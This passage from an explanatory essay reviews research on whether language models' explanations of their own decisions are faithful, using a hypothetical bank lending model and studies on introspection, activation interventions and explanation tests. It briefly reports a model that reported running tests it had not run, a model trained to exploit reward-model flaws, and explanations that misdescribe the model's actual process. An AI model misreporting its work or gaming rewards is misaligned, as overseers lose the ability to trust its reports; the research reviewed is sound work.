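Other studies of privileged access have reached conflicting results, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as whether a number they would give was odd or even. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions about its own answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about them, although GPT-4o had trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. The advantage was limited to simple tasks, and the models struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories.

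Binder and his co-authors suggest that a model might work out its answer internally and then report a property of that answer. In the loan example, the model could then predict that it will refuse an applicant even if it doesn't know why.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to asking about causes. It trained models to predict whether a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about its own behaviour and found that other models trained on the same data did substantially worse.

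These results seem to conflict with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found no such advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted how edits to a prompt would affect each other's behaviour. The types of question may explain the difference. Qwen3-8B can partly predict its response to a hint by working out how it would answer the multiple-choice question, but Llama can't work out Qwen's answer in the same way. This method wouldn't help as much with the more varied behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also found some support for the similarity argument, because Llama 3 8B described the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did.

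Two other tests found no privileged access. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's replies didn't match its own probabilities any better than they matched those of other models.

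*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the sampling temperature at which they had written a sentence, and asked other models to judge it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judge their own temperature no better than they judge other models' temperatures. But the network doesn't receive the temperature as an input, so a model could fail this test and still know how it weighs income in a decision.

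*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) contains the experiment most like the bank's problem, the one with randomly chosen decision weights. Further training on 50 examples of accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from about 0.5 to 0.74 in one model and 0.75 in the other, for decisions that the examples didn't cover. The correlation also rose for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

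The bank could use such training whether or not this counts as introspection. But it would first have to find the true weights for some decisions, which requires interventions.

### Earlier, less favourable results

Older studies were more pessimistic. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that self-explanations were very convincing to people, but that how convincing they were didn't correlate with simulatability. Chen and colleagues measured only how accurate predictions were with explanations, not how much the explanations improved them. Some of their second questions also tested general knowledge. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram, the explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

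*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested models' explanations by using them to change the input, then asking the model again. In one example, Llama 2 70B judged a candidate with a biology degree unsuitable for a software job. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. In a new conversation, it approved the edited CV, so the explanation passed. In other tests, a model listed or blacked out the words it considered important, and the explanation passed if the model could no longer answer without them.

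Llama 2 70B's edits passed consistently only on film reviews, while its lists of important words worked only on two other tasks. Because of this variation, the paper concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

An edit can also pass this test without being informative. "With an income of ten million, the answer would have been Approve" is probably true but doesn't help the applicant. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models often gave answers like this. When o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to edit a house's description so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

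The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the decision. On a task about predicting people's incomes, the share of edits that worked fell from an average of 97% to 36%, mostly because the models changed too little. Inconsistent decisions don't explain these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

These findings are compatible with a positive NSG. An explanation can correctly identify income as a factor, which helps a predictor, even if the model can't accurately give the income threshold. But an applicant who asks what income would change the decision needs that threshold.

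### Predicting from the wrong factor

An explanation can also improve predictions by citing something that merely tends to accompany the real cause. Models A and B, which decide by income and by postcode respectively, both gave low income as the reason for refusing the same applicant. A predictor who believes this will expect approval for anyone with a higher income and refusal for everyone else. Suppose the bank tests the explanation on 100 similar applicants, and that people with higher incomes mostly live outside the districts on model B's list:

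| Applicants | Number | Prediction from the explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, unlisted postcode | 40 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Higher income, listed postcode | 10 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, unlisted postcode | 10 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, listed postcode | 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If predictors are right half the time without the explanation, model A has an NSG of 1. Model B has an NSG of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, well above that of any of the 18 real models, even though its explanation names a factor the model never uses.

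The test distinguishes the two models, which re-runs could not do, no matter how many. But the bank has only one model, and a score of 0.6 could also come from a model that decides mainly by income and makes exceptions. Drawing cases from real data makes it harder to tell which kind of model the bank has, because factors that are correlated in the population tend to change together in the test.

An example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has the same ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her managerial job as the main reason. It gave the opposite answer for a Black divorced woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, and it misled the predictors about the second answer. But race and marital status changed together, so this pair can't show which one changed the answer,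 whereas a test that changed one at a time could.

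## What does evidence from inside the model add?

When the bank edits a loan application and reads the new decision, it sees only the model's input and output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind cannot measure faithfulness and show only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, which they call self-consistency. A faithful explanation has to pass such a test, but an unfaithful one can pass too, because the part of the network that decides and the part that writes the explanation may be entirely separate.

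They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which doesn't require anyone to write edited inputs. It uses Shapley values to share out the result among the input tokens:

1. Compute how much each input token contributed to the probability of the decision.
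2. Divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that only the proportions matter.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Compare the two lists of proportions.

If φⱼ is the Shapley value of input token j, its contribution ratio is

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

Suppose that income, employment and postcode contribute 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 to the refusal. Divided by their total, these contributions give ratios of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the ratios for the explanation "income too low" are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.17/0.66, or about 0.26. A cosine of 1 would mean that the model drew on the application in the same proportions for the refusal and the explanation.

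The measure can miss an unfaithful explanation because it tracks which inputs led the model to write the explanation, not what the explanation means. For example, the model might associate the applicant's district with poverty, so that the postcode makes the phrase "income too low" more likely. The ratios for the decision and the explanation could then match almost perfectly, although the explanation never mentions the postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency and say that a true measure of faithfulness doesn't exist yet. CC-SHAP computes Shapley values by masking parts of the input, so it gets only slightly closer to the model's internals than the tests they criticise.

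Their objection holds for claims about how the model reached its decision, which no set of edited applications can establish. But behavioural evidence is enough to test the claim that a higher income would have changed the decision. If the bank raises the income on the application and the model still refuses, the claim is false, whatever the model's activations look like. "Self-consistency" is also a misleading name for this kind of check, because it compares the model's stated reason with how its decisions respond to a change, not with another of its statements.

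### Changing a model's activations

Researchers have to intervene inside the network to test a claim about process. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A researcher records the activations from one run, then runs the model again, changes some of them partway through, and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered numbers. The researcher might remove a component of the activations or copy in numbers from a run on a different application. If the decision changes, the altered activations influenced it.

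Reading the activations without changing them is not enough to show that the model uses the information they contain. A researcher can train a simple classifier to recover the postcode from the activations, but as Madsen and colleagues point out, the classifier's success shows only that the information is present.

The other difficulty is knowing which numbers to change, since a single unit of the network usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

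Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active, which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". So Texas was an intermediate step, although the prompt never mentioned it.

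Editing the form can show the bank that the postcode matters, but not whether the model is responding to the place itself or to an assumption about the income or ethnicity of people who live there. If suppressing the model's feature for one of those assumptions removed the postcode's effect, the bank would know that the postcode was influencing the decision through that assumption.

Sometimes an internal test supports the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which other symptom to check for in a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite,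 a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that it had also represented. The diagnosis it cited had therefore influenced its answer. The researchers could not have tested this by deleting "preeclampsia" from the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain the word.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The clearest known mismatch between an explanation and an internal process involves simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Inside the network, two paths ran in parallel:

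- One path estimated the size of the sum. It combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92".
- The other path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5.

Together the paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers did not find it in the model's computation. They found the same two paths when they repeated the analysis on the prompt that included the request for a one-word answer.

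Interventions support this account. In a companion paper, the same team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The last digit was wrong but the tens digit was still right, as expected if separate paths produced them. The account is incomplete, though. The model would get 98 if it treated both numbers as ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

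Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing the sum "in its head". The same kind of imitation would lead a lending model to write "income too low".

The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. It also predicts the model's answer whenever the model is right, since both methods then give the same sum. The explanation would therefore score well on tests based on predicting the next answer, and only evidence from inside the model shows that it describes the wrong process. But this was one question to one model, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, so the example doesn't show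 how often explanations misdescribe a process.

### Shared features and their effect on the answer

Looking inside a model does not by itself produce causal evidence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much two internal states had in common and how much the common part mattered. It studied chains of thought in five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions.

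Each model answered a question once directly and once after written reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations at the point where the model gave its answer, and used one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, to find which features were active each time. They then computed three measures of overlap, including the Jaccard overlap of the two sets and the cosine of the two lists of feature strengths. For the causal measure, they removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the fall in the probability of the answer:

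Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features).

The overlap was fairly high, and the shared features did support the answer: removing them greatly lowered its probability, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted how much the probability fell. The correlations between the two ranged from negligible to weak, and were sometimes negative in early layers. Among cases with above-median overlap (cosine), 54% also had an above-median drop in probability (Δp), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

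One reason for the difference is that overlap depends on which features are active and how strongly, while Δp also depends on what the later layers do with those features. A researcher who measured only overlap might conclude that a model's reasoning and its direct answer had the same causes, even if the features they shared did little to produce the answer.

Δp has limits as a measure of faithfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so the result depends on where the researchers intervene. It also tests whether the reasoning and the direct answer have a common basis, not whether the written reasons are true. Wang and colleagues found that the text didn't always mention the concepts that mattered. But they removed all the shared features in a layer together, so Δp can't show how much any single concept contributed.

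### Descriptions of activations in plain English

A newer method turns activations directly into sentences. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool of this kind to argue that a model knew it hadn't run the tests it reported. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, examines what such sentences can establish.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

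FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

The paper objects that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser writes that an activation appears on apologetic words such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Training therefore does little to make the second half accurate, although that half is the one that explains the model's behaviour.

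The Anthropic researchers who developed the method ran an experiment that fits this argument. They deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The reconstructor was apparently responding to how close a claim was to the subject, and truth helped mainly because true claims tend to be closest. The researchers also found that the rate of invented details didn't fall during training. They didn't run the deletion test on claims about the model's own reasoning, which are the claims that matter for an explanation.

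The descriptions can still help researchers find causes. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched language, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English speaker as Russian. The researchers followed up this hypothesis and confirmed it when they found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

The descriptions can also guide interventions. In a test on rhyming verse, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded" altered the model's choices. The researchers took this as evidence of what the model believed. The October paper accepts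 that the activation influenced the choice, but points out that the activation might instead represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, and the edit would have the same effect in either case.

If a description of the lending model's activations mentioned the postcode, the bank would have a good reason to edit the postcode on some applications to see whether the decision changes, but it wouldn't yet have evidence that the postcode caused the refusal. Hidden motives are harder to check, because researchers often have no independent way to find out the model's actual goal.

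### Training explanations to match attribution scores

Developers could also try to make explanations faithful by training the model to base its explanation on the same parts of the input as its decision. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this with two small Llama models. CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, so they used two faster attribution methods. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text.

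For each multiple-choice question, the model gave an answer and then five explanations. The researchers scored how much each input word influenced the answer and each explanation, then used rank correlation to measure how closely each explanation's scores matched the answer's. They preferred rank correlation to cosine similarity, which gave good and bad explanations nearly the same score. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation with the closest match over the one with the weakest.

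Training on the best explanations, with bad ones for contrast, raised agreement, but from a low base. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average correlation measured with LIME rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training only on the best explanations lowered it to 0.107. The gains from contrastive training carried over to other question sets with little change in accuracy.

The improvements did not carry over to other attribution methods. A model trained to agree with LIME improved little when measured by LIG, and vice versa. The two methods also gave different results for the untrained model, whose average correlation on the same questions was about 0.42 by LIG, more than twice the figure by LIME. When both methods were used to rank the same five explanations, the top choice matched only about 20% of the time. Two unrelated rankings would match that often by chance, although Admoni and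 colleagues describe the agreement between the rankings as moderate.

They conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance, and that users should pick the one that suits their purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how the decision changes when a fact on the form changes, and neither LIME nor LIG measures this directly. LIME replaces words with a padding token, which may show how the model reacts to damaged text. LIG follows the model's response along a path of artificial inputs, most of which don't correspond to any text.

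Even perfect attribution scores would share CC-SHAP's problem, because they would show which words led the model to write an explanation but not whether the explanation is true. Training can also raise agreement by changing the decision instead of the explanation. Gains were generally largest when the trained model produced both. With Llama 3.2 3B on the common-sense questions, training raised the LIME correlation by 9.7% when the trained model also made the decisions, but by only 0.6% when it explained the original model's decisions. Testing whether the explanations had become more faithful would require changing the factors they cite and checking whether the decisions change.

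### Where internal evidence falls short

The most detailed internal methods don't work on most prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their analysis gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic's summary, analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours, and a loan application is usually longer. The analysis also traces a substitute network that imitates the original imperfectly, and it doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. So if the analysis found no feature for the postcode, the bank couldn't conclude that the postcode had no effect.

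Parallel paths make negative results harder to interpret. Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied activated several paths to the answer. For example, one path led from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing one path may leave the answer unchanged because another is enough to produce it, just as changing the income may not reverse a refusal that the postcode would also have caused.

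The size of a path's contribution can also be a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it. The team studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for soup. The path from the features representing those flaws was weak, and most of the support came from general recipe features. Yet suppressing the weak path changed the answer to "vegetables".

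A positive result can also be an artefact of the intervention. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues often set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may put the network into a state that no real text would produce. The output may then reflect how the network behaves when disrupted. Deleting a line from a form raises the same problem. Madsen and colleagues argue that an intervention is valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered state, for example because the new value lies within the feature's normal range. Their company builds models designed to meet this condition, so it has an interest in the argument, but the concern applies to any internal edit. The Texas experiment partly addresses this concern, because random disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had substituted.

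The features found depend on how the analysis is done. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and randomised autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they changed the size and sparsity of the autoencoder for one model. Individual Δp values correlated above 0.8 with the originals, so the settings made little difference to which cases they judged faithful.

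Even addition has more than one published account. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. Moving along the helix corresponds to counting upwards, and its turns keep track of repeating properties such as the last digit. The models add by combining the helices for the two numbers, which the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. Like the account of two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one doesn't include carrying the 1. The two accounts could describe the same process using different tools, or the models could add in different ways.

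## Are stable explanations more faithful in experiments?

The two invented lending models, A and B, showed that a perfectly stable explanation can name the wrong cause. Stable explanations might still be right more often in practice, which would make stability useful evidence, though not a guarantee. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each explanation varies across runs, then test whether changing the factors it cites changes the decision it explains more often than expected by chance. Bolla and colleagues come closest to doing this. At first sight, their results suggest that more stable explanations tend to be less faithful.

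### Removing the concepts a model cites

The six models in the study answered 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. The models were prompted to reason step by step, then list a few key clinical concepts, then answer, so the cited concepts were part of a chain of thought. Each model answered each question ten times, and stability was measured across those ten responses.

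To test a model's reasons, the researchers removed the five concepts it had cited from the question, one at a time, and asked again each time. They counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer. The causal score is the share of cited concepts that passed this test, which was 23.3% overall.

| Model | Similarity of reasoning across runs | Answer consistency | Removals that changed the answer | Paraphrases that changed the answer |
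|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.92 | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 28% | 51% |

MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 make the most striking pair. MiniMax's reasoning hardly varied, but few of its cited concepts passed. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied the most, and it had the highest causal score. (The causal scores in this table average 25%, not 23.3%, and another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for some models, so small differences between rows mean little.)

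### Stable answers and stable explanations

The study's main statistical result is a correlation of −0.466 between answer consistency and the causal score, across 900 combinations of model and question. The correlation was negative for each of the six models, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. But answer consistency only measures whether a model repeats its answer, so it can't show whether the model's reasons are stable. For example, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 0.92, although DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied far more.

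Bolla and colleagues don't report the corresponding correlation for the similarity of the reasoning. The six model averages in the table give a correlation of −0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.97 to 0.19. Six models are too few to tell whether the true correlation is strongly negative or slightly positive.

They also sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by how often the models answered them correctly. The causal score rose with difficulty in all six models, while the similarity of the reasoning changed comparatively little. If stable reasoning were much less faithful than unstable reasoning, the similarity should have fallen as the causal score rose. This suggests that stability and faithfulness are only weakly related, though just 23 questions counted as hard.

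### How often an answer changes by chance

Even the correlation for stable answers may be mostly an artefact. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives one of them with probability p. Two independent runs of the same question then differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

The probability that the answer changes by chance is 9.5% when p = 0.95 and 42% when p = 0.7. The removal test would count every such change as evidence that the removed concept was causal, so answer consistency and the causal score would be negatively correlated even if no cited concept affected the answer.

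With five options, the chance that two runs give different answers is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, which is at least one minus the probability of the most common answer. OpenBioLLM's average consistency of 0.73 therefore implies that its answer changes on at least 27% of re-runs of the same question, and removing a cited concept changed it 28% of the time. MedGemma's consistency of 0.96 implies that its answer changes by chance on at most about 8% of re-runs. Removing a cited concept changed it 23% of the time, so some of the concepts it cited probably mattered.

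These comparisons assume that the removals used the same sampling settings as the ten repeated runs. Bolla and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for the repeated runs but don't report one for the removals, and they seem to have asked each altered question only once.

Running the removals at temperature 0 would eliminate most of the sampling noise but not the artefact. A model whose answers vary at temperature 0.7 has two options that are nearly tied, and almost any edit can change which one it picks. The noise baseline would then have to come from edits that preserve the meaning. The study already includes three paraphrases of every question, which each model also answered.

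For GLM and MiniMax, removing a cited concept changed the answer about as often as rewording the question did. For OpenBioLLM, rewording changed it far more often. The other three models changed their answers more often after a removal than after a rewording, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 13 for MedGemma and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting the rewording rate from each causal score weakens the score's correlation with the similarity of the reasoning from −0.74 to −0.23.

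That subtraction is rough and probably too large, because a paraphrase rewords the whole question while a removal changes only one phrase, and at least one of the paraphrases dropped clinical details. Still, it shows how much of the apparent penalty for stability could come from how the study scored the removals.

The noise also doesn't average out within a question, because all five removals are compared with the same original answer. If that answer happens to be one the model gives less often, most of the removals will seem to change it. This may explain MedGemma's odd causal score of 0.90 on the questions where its answer consistency was below 0.70. Given its overall consistency, there were at most about 20 such questions.

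Bolla and colleagues also found that correct answers had a lower causal score than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them. But models tend to be less certain about their wrong answers, so chance changes would produce a gap in the same direction.

### Scores that allow for chance

Repeated runs of both versions of a question remove most of this problem. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) runs the original prompt ten times and keeps it only if one answer appears in at least 70% of the valid runs. It then removes a segment s of the prompt and runs the shortened version several times. If c is the share of original runs that give the usual answer and c₋ₛ is the share after the removal, the segment's effect is

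(c − c₋ₛ) / c,

with negative values set to zero. When the usual answer appears 70% of the time both with and without the segment, the effect is (0.7 − 0.7)/0.7 = 0, whereas comparing single runs would report a change 42% of the time.

A small bias remains because random differences count toward the score only when they are above zero. With ten runs of each version, an irrelevant segment would get an average score of roughly 0.1 when c is about 0.7. An unstable model would therefore look slightly more responsive than it is.

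Karvonen and colleagues used two other safeguards when they turned their experiments on prompts into test questions. They ran each experiment again and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up. They also counted an edit as having a real effect only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. This threshold guards well against chance but excludes smaller effects, such as a postcode raising the refusal rate by 20 points, which would matter a great deal to applicants.

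### Concepts that were never in the question

A worked example from Bolla and colleagues illustrates another weakness of the removal test. GPT-4o-mini read about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone. The concepts it cited included DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The case as printed mentions neither, and DiGeorge syndrome is a diagnosis the model inferred. Bolla and colleagues still count both concepts as causal because removing them changed the answer.

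If a term isn't in the question, deleting it leaves the question unchanged, so any change in the answer is due to chance. Hypoparathyroidism is another name for low parathyroid hormone, so in that case the removal may have deleted the option the model chose. The paper doesn't explain how it handled such concepts.

Absent concepts would add to the negative correlation. The test counts them as unused when the model repeats its answer and as causal when the answer changes, which happens more often with an inconsistent model. Researchers would have to intervene inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with preeclampsia, to test whether an inferred diagnosis influenced the answer.

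*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. It then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker. Across ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, tested on 100 MedQA questions, only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues found that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made correct answers wrong, with a difference of 28 percentage points for ChatGPT-5. They interpret this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but acknowledge that the redaction marks themselves may have affected the answers.

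Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, asking the same question again will correct it 70% of the time. If its first answer is right, asking again will produce a wrong answer only 30% of the time. The study can't rule this out because it used default sampling settings and didn't measure how often answers change when the same question is repeated. ChatGPT-5 got only eight questions wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 54 points.

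Low scores on exam questions could also occur without any fault in the model. Several clues in a question can each be enough for the diagnosis, like model C's two reasons to refuse a loan, so removing any one of them changes nothing. MiniMax's causal score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, which would make sense if easy questions contain more clues that point to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues think the models more likely take shortcuts on easy questions. Removing one concept at a time can't distinguish the two explanations, and they recommend that future work remove several together.

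### Agreement between models

Bolla and colleagues also compared the models in pairs. Across all 15 pairs, the two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the Jaccard overlap of the concepts they cited averaged only 8.8%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%. The researchers conclude that two models can agree on an answer without corroborating each other's reasoning.

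That advice is sensible, but the overlap figure is weaker evidence for it than it appears. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited also overlapped by only about 7% on average, ranging from 3% to 13% depending on the model. The overlap between two different models was at least as high as this, so it can't show that they reasoned differently. Much of the variation probably comes from wording.

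The gap between text similarity and concept overlap also affects how to read the first column of the table, because the two measures rank the models differently. GLM has a higher text similarity than DeepSeek-R1 (0.83 versus 0.66) but a lower concept overlap (0.03 versus 0.11). Anyone claiming that "stable explanations are less faithful" would therefore need to specify which measure they are using.

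### A study with a different pattern

Teofili and colleagues compared the importance rankings that models gave under three kinds of prompt when matching records, and also tested whether those rankings were faithful. They removed the highest-ranked 10% of the fields or words, then progressively more, up to 90%, and recorded how quickly the model's accuracy dropped. If a ranking is faithful, accuracy should drop sharply early on.

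Of the three models, ChatGPT-5 had the most stable and most faithful rankings, the opposite of the pattern for MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1. Chance is also less likely to explain this result, because repeated runs varied little.

There is a similar hint within two of the models, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. For both, the rankings from the step-by-step prompt and the prompt with worked examples agreed more steadily with each other than with the rankings from the plain prompt. These two prompts also produced more faithful rankings than the plain one when the models ranked whole fields. If two prompts both bring a model's rankings closer to the truth, those rankings should become more alike.

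But the pattern didn't hold for the study's other form of explanation, in which the models had to edit a record so that the decision would change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's edits worked more often than the other models' but tended to vary more between prompts. Three models are also too few to separate the effect of stability from that of general ability, since a more capable model might do better on both measures without either causing the other. And averages for whole datasets don't show whether the explanations that stayed the same for a particular pair of records were more faithful, which is what the bank would need to know about a particular refusal.

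### Editing a rubric when the right answer is known

Removal tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what the answer should be once a concept is gone. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where the correct answer after a change is known exactly. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one example, Qwen3-8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false and had the model continue from the edited rubric, it gave a grade of 6, so in this case the grade followed the rubric.

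They did the same with checklists for fact-checking, queries for checking claims about tables, and line-by-line traces of short Python programs. All 12 models ran at temperature 0. The researchers first checked whether each model's decision agreed with its own rubric, checklist, query or trace. This is a test of self-consistency. They then checked whether the new decision agreed with the edited version. These are the averages over the 12 models:

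| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Claims about tables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Python programs | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues report that agreement fell from about 0.72 to 0.49 when the edited case had to match too. The table's figures are slightly lower because these published averages appear to leave out the largest model. Part of the fall is inevitable, because passing two checks is harder than passing one. Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem, and agreement still fell by 15 points on fact-checking and 16 on Python programs, but by only 5 on chemistry grading. It rose on claims about tables, mostly because the models had been poor at working out the results of their own queries.

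Re-running the models at temperature 0 would have shown almost no difference between them, but on fact-checking, their agreement after the edit ranged from 0.11 to 0.85.

Self-consistency predicted faithfulness better on some tasks than on others. On chemistry grading, the models that agreed with their own rubrics mostly followed the edited ones too. On Python programs, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the highest agreement between trace and answer before the trace was edited (0.74) and the lowest afterward (0.17). It could apparently work out the result from the program itself, so its original trace and answer agreed because both were right, even though the answer didn't depend on the trace.

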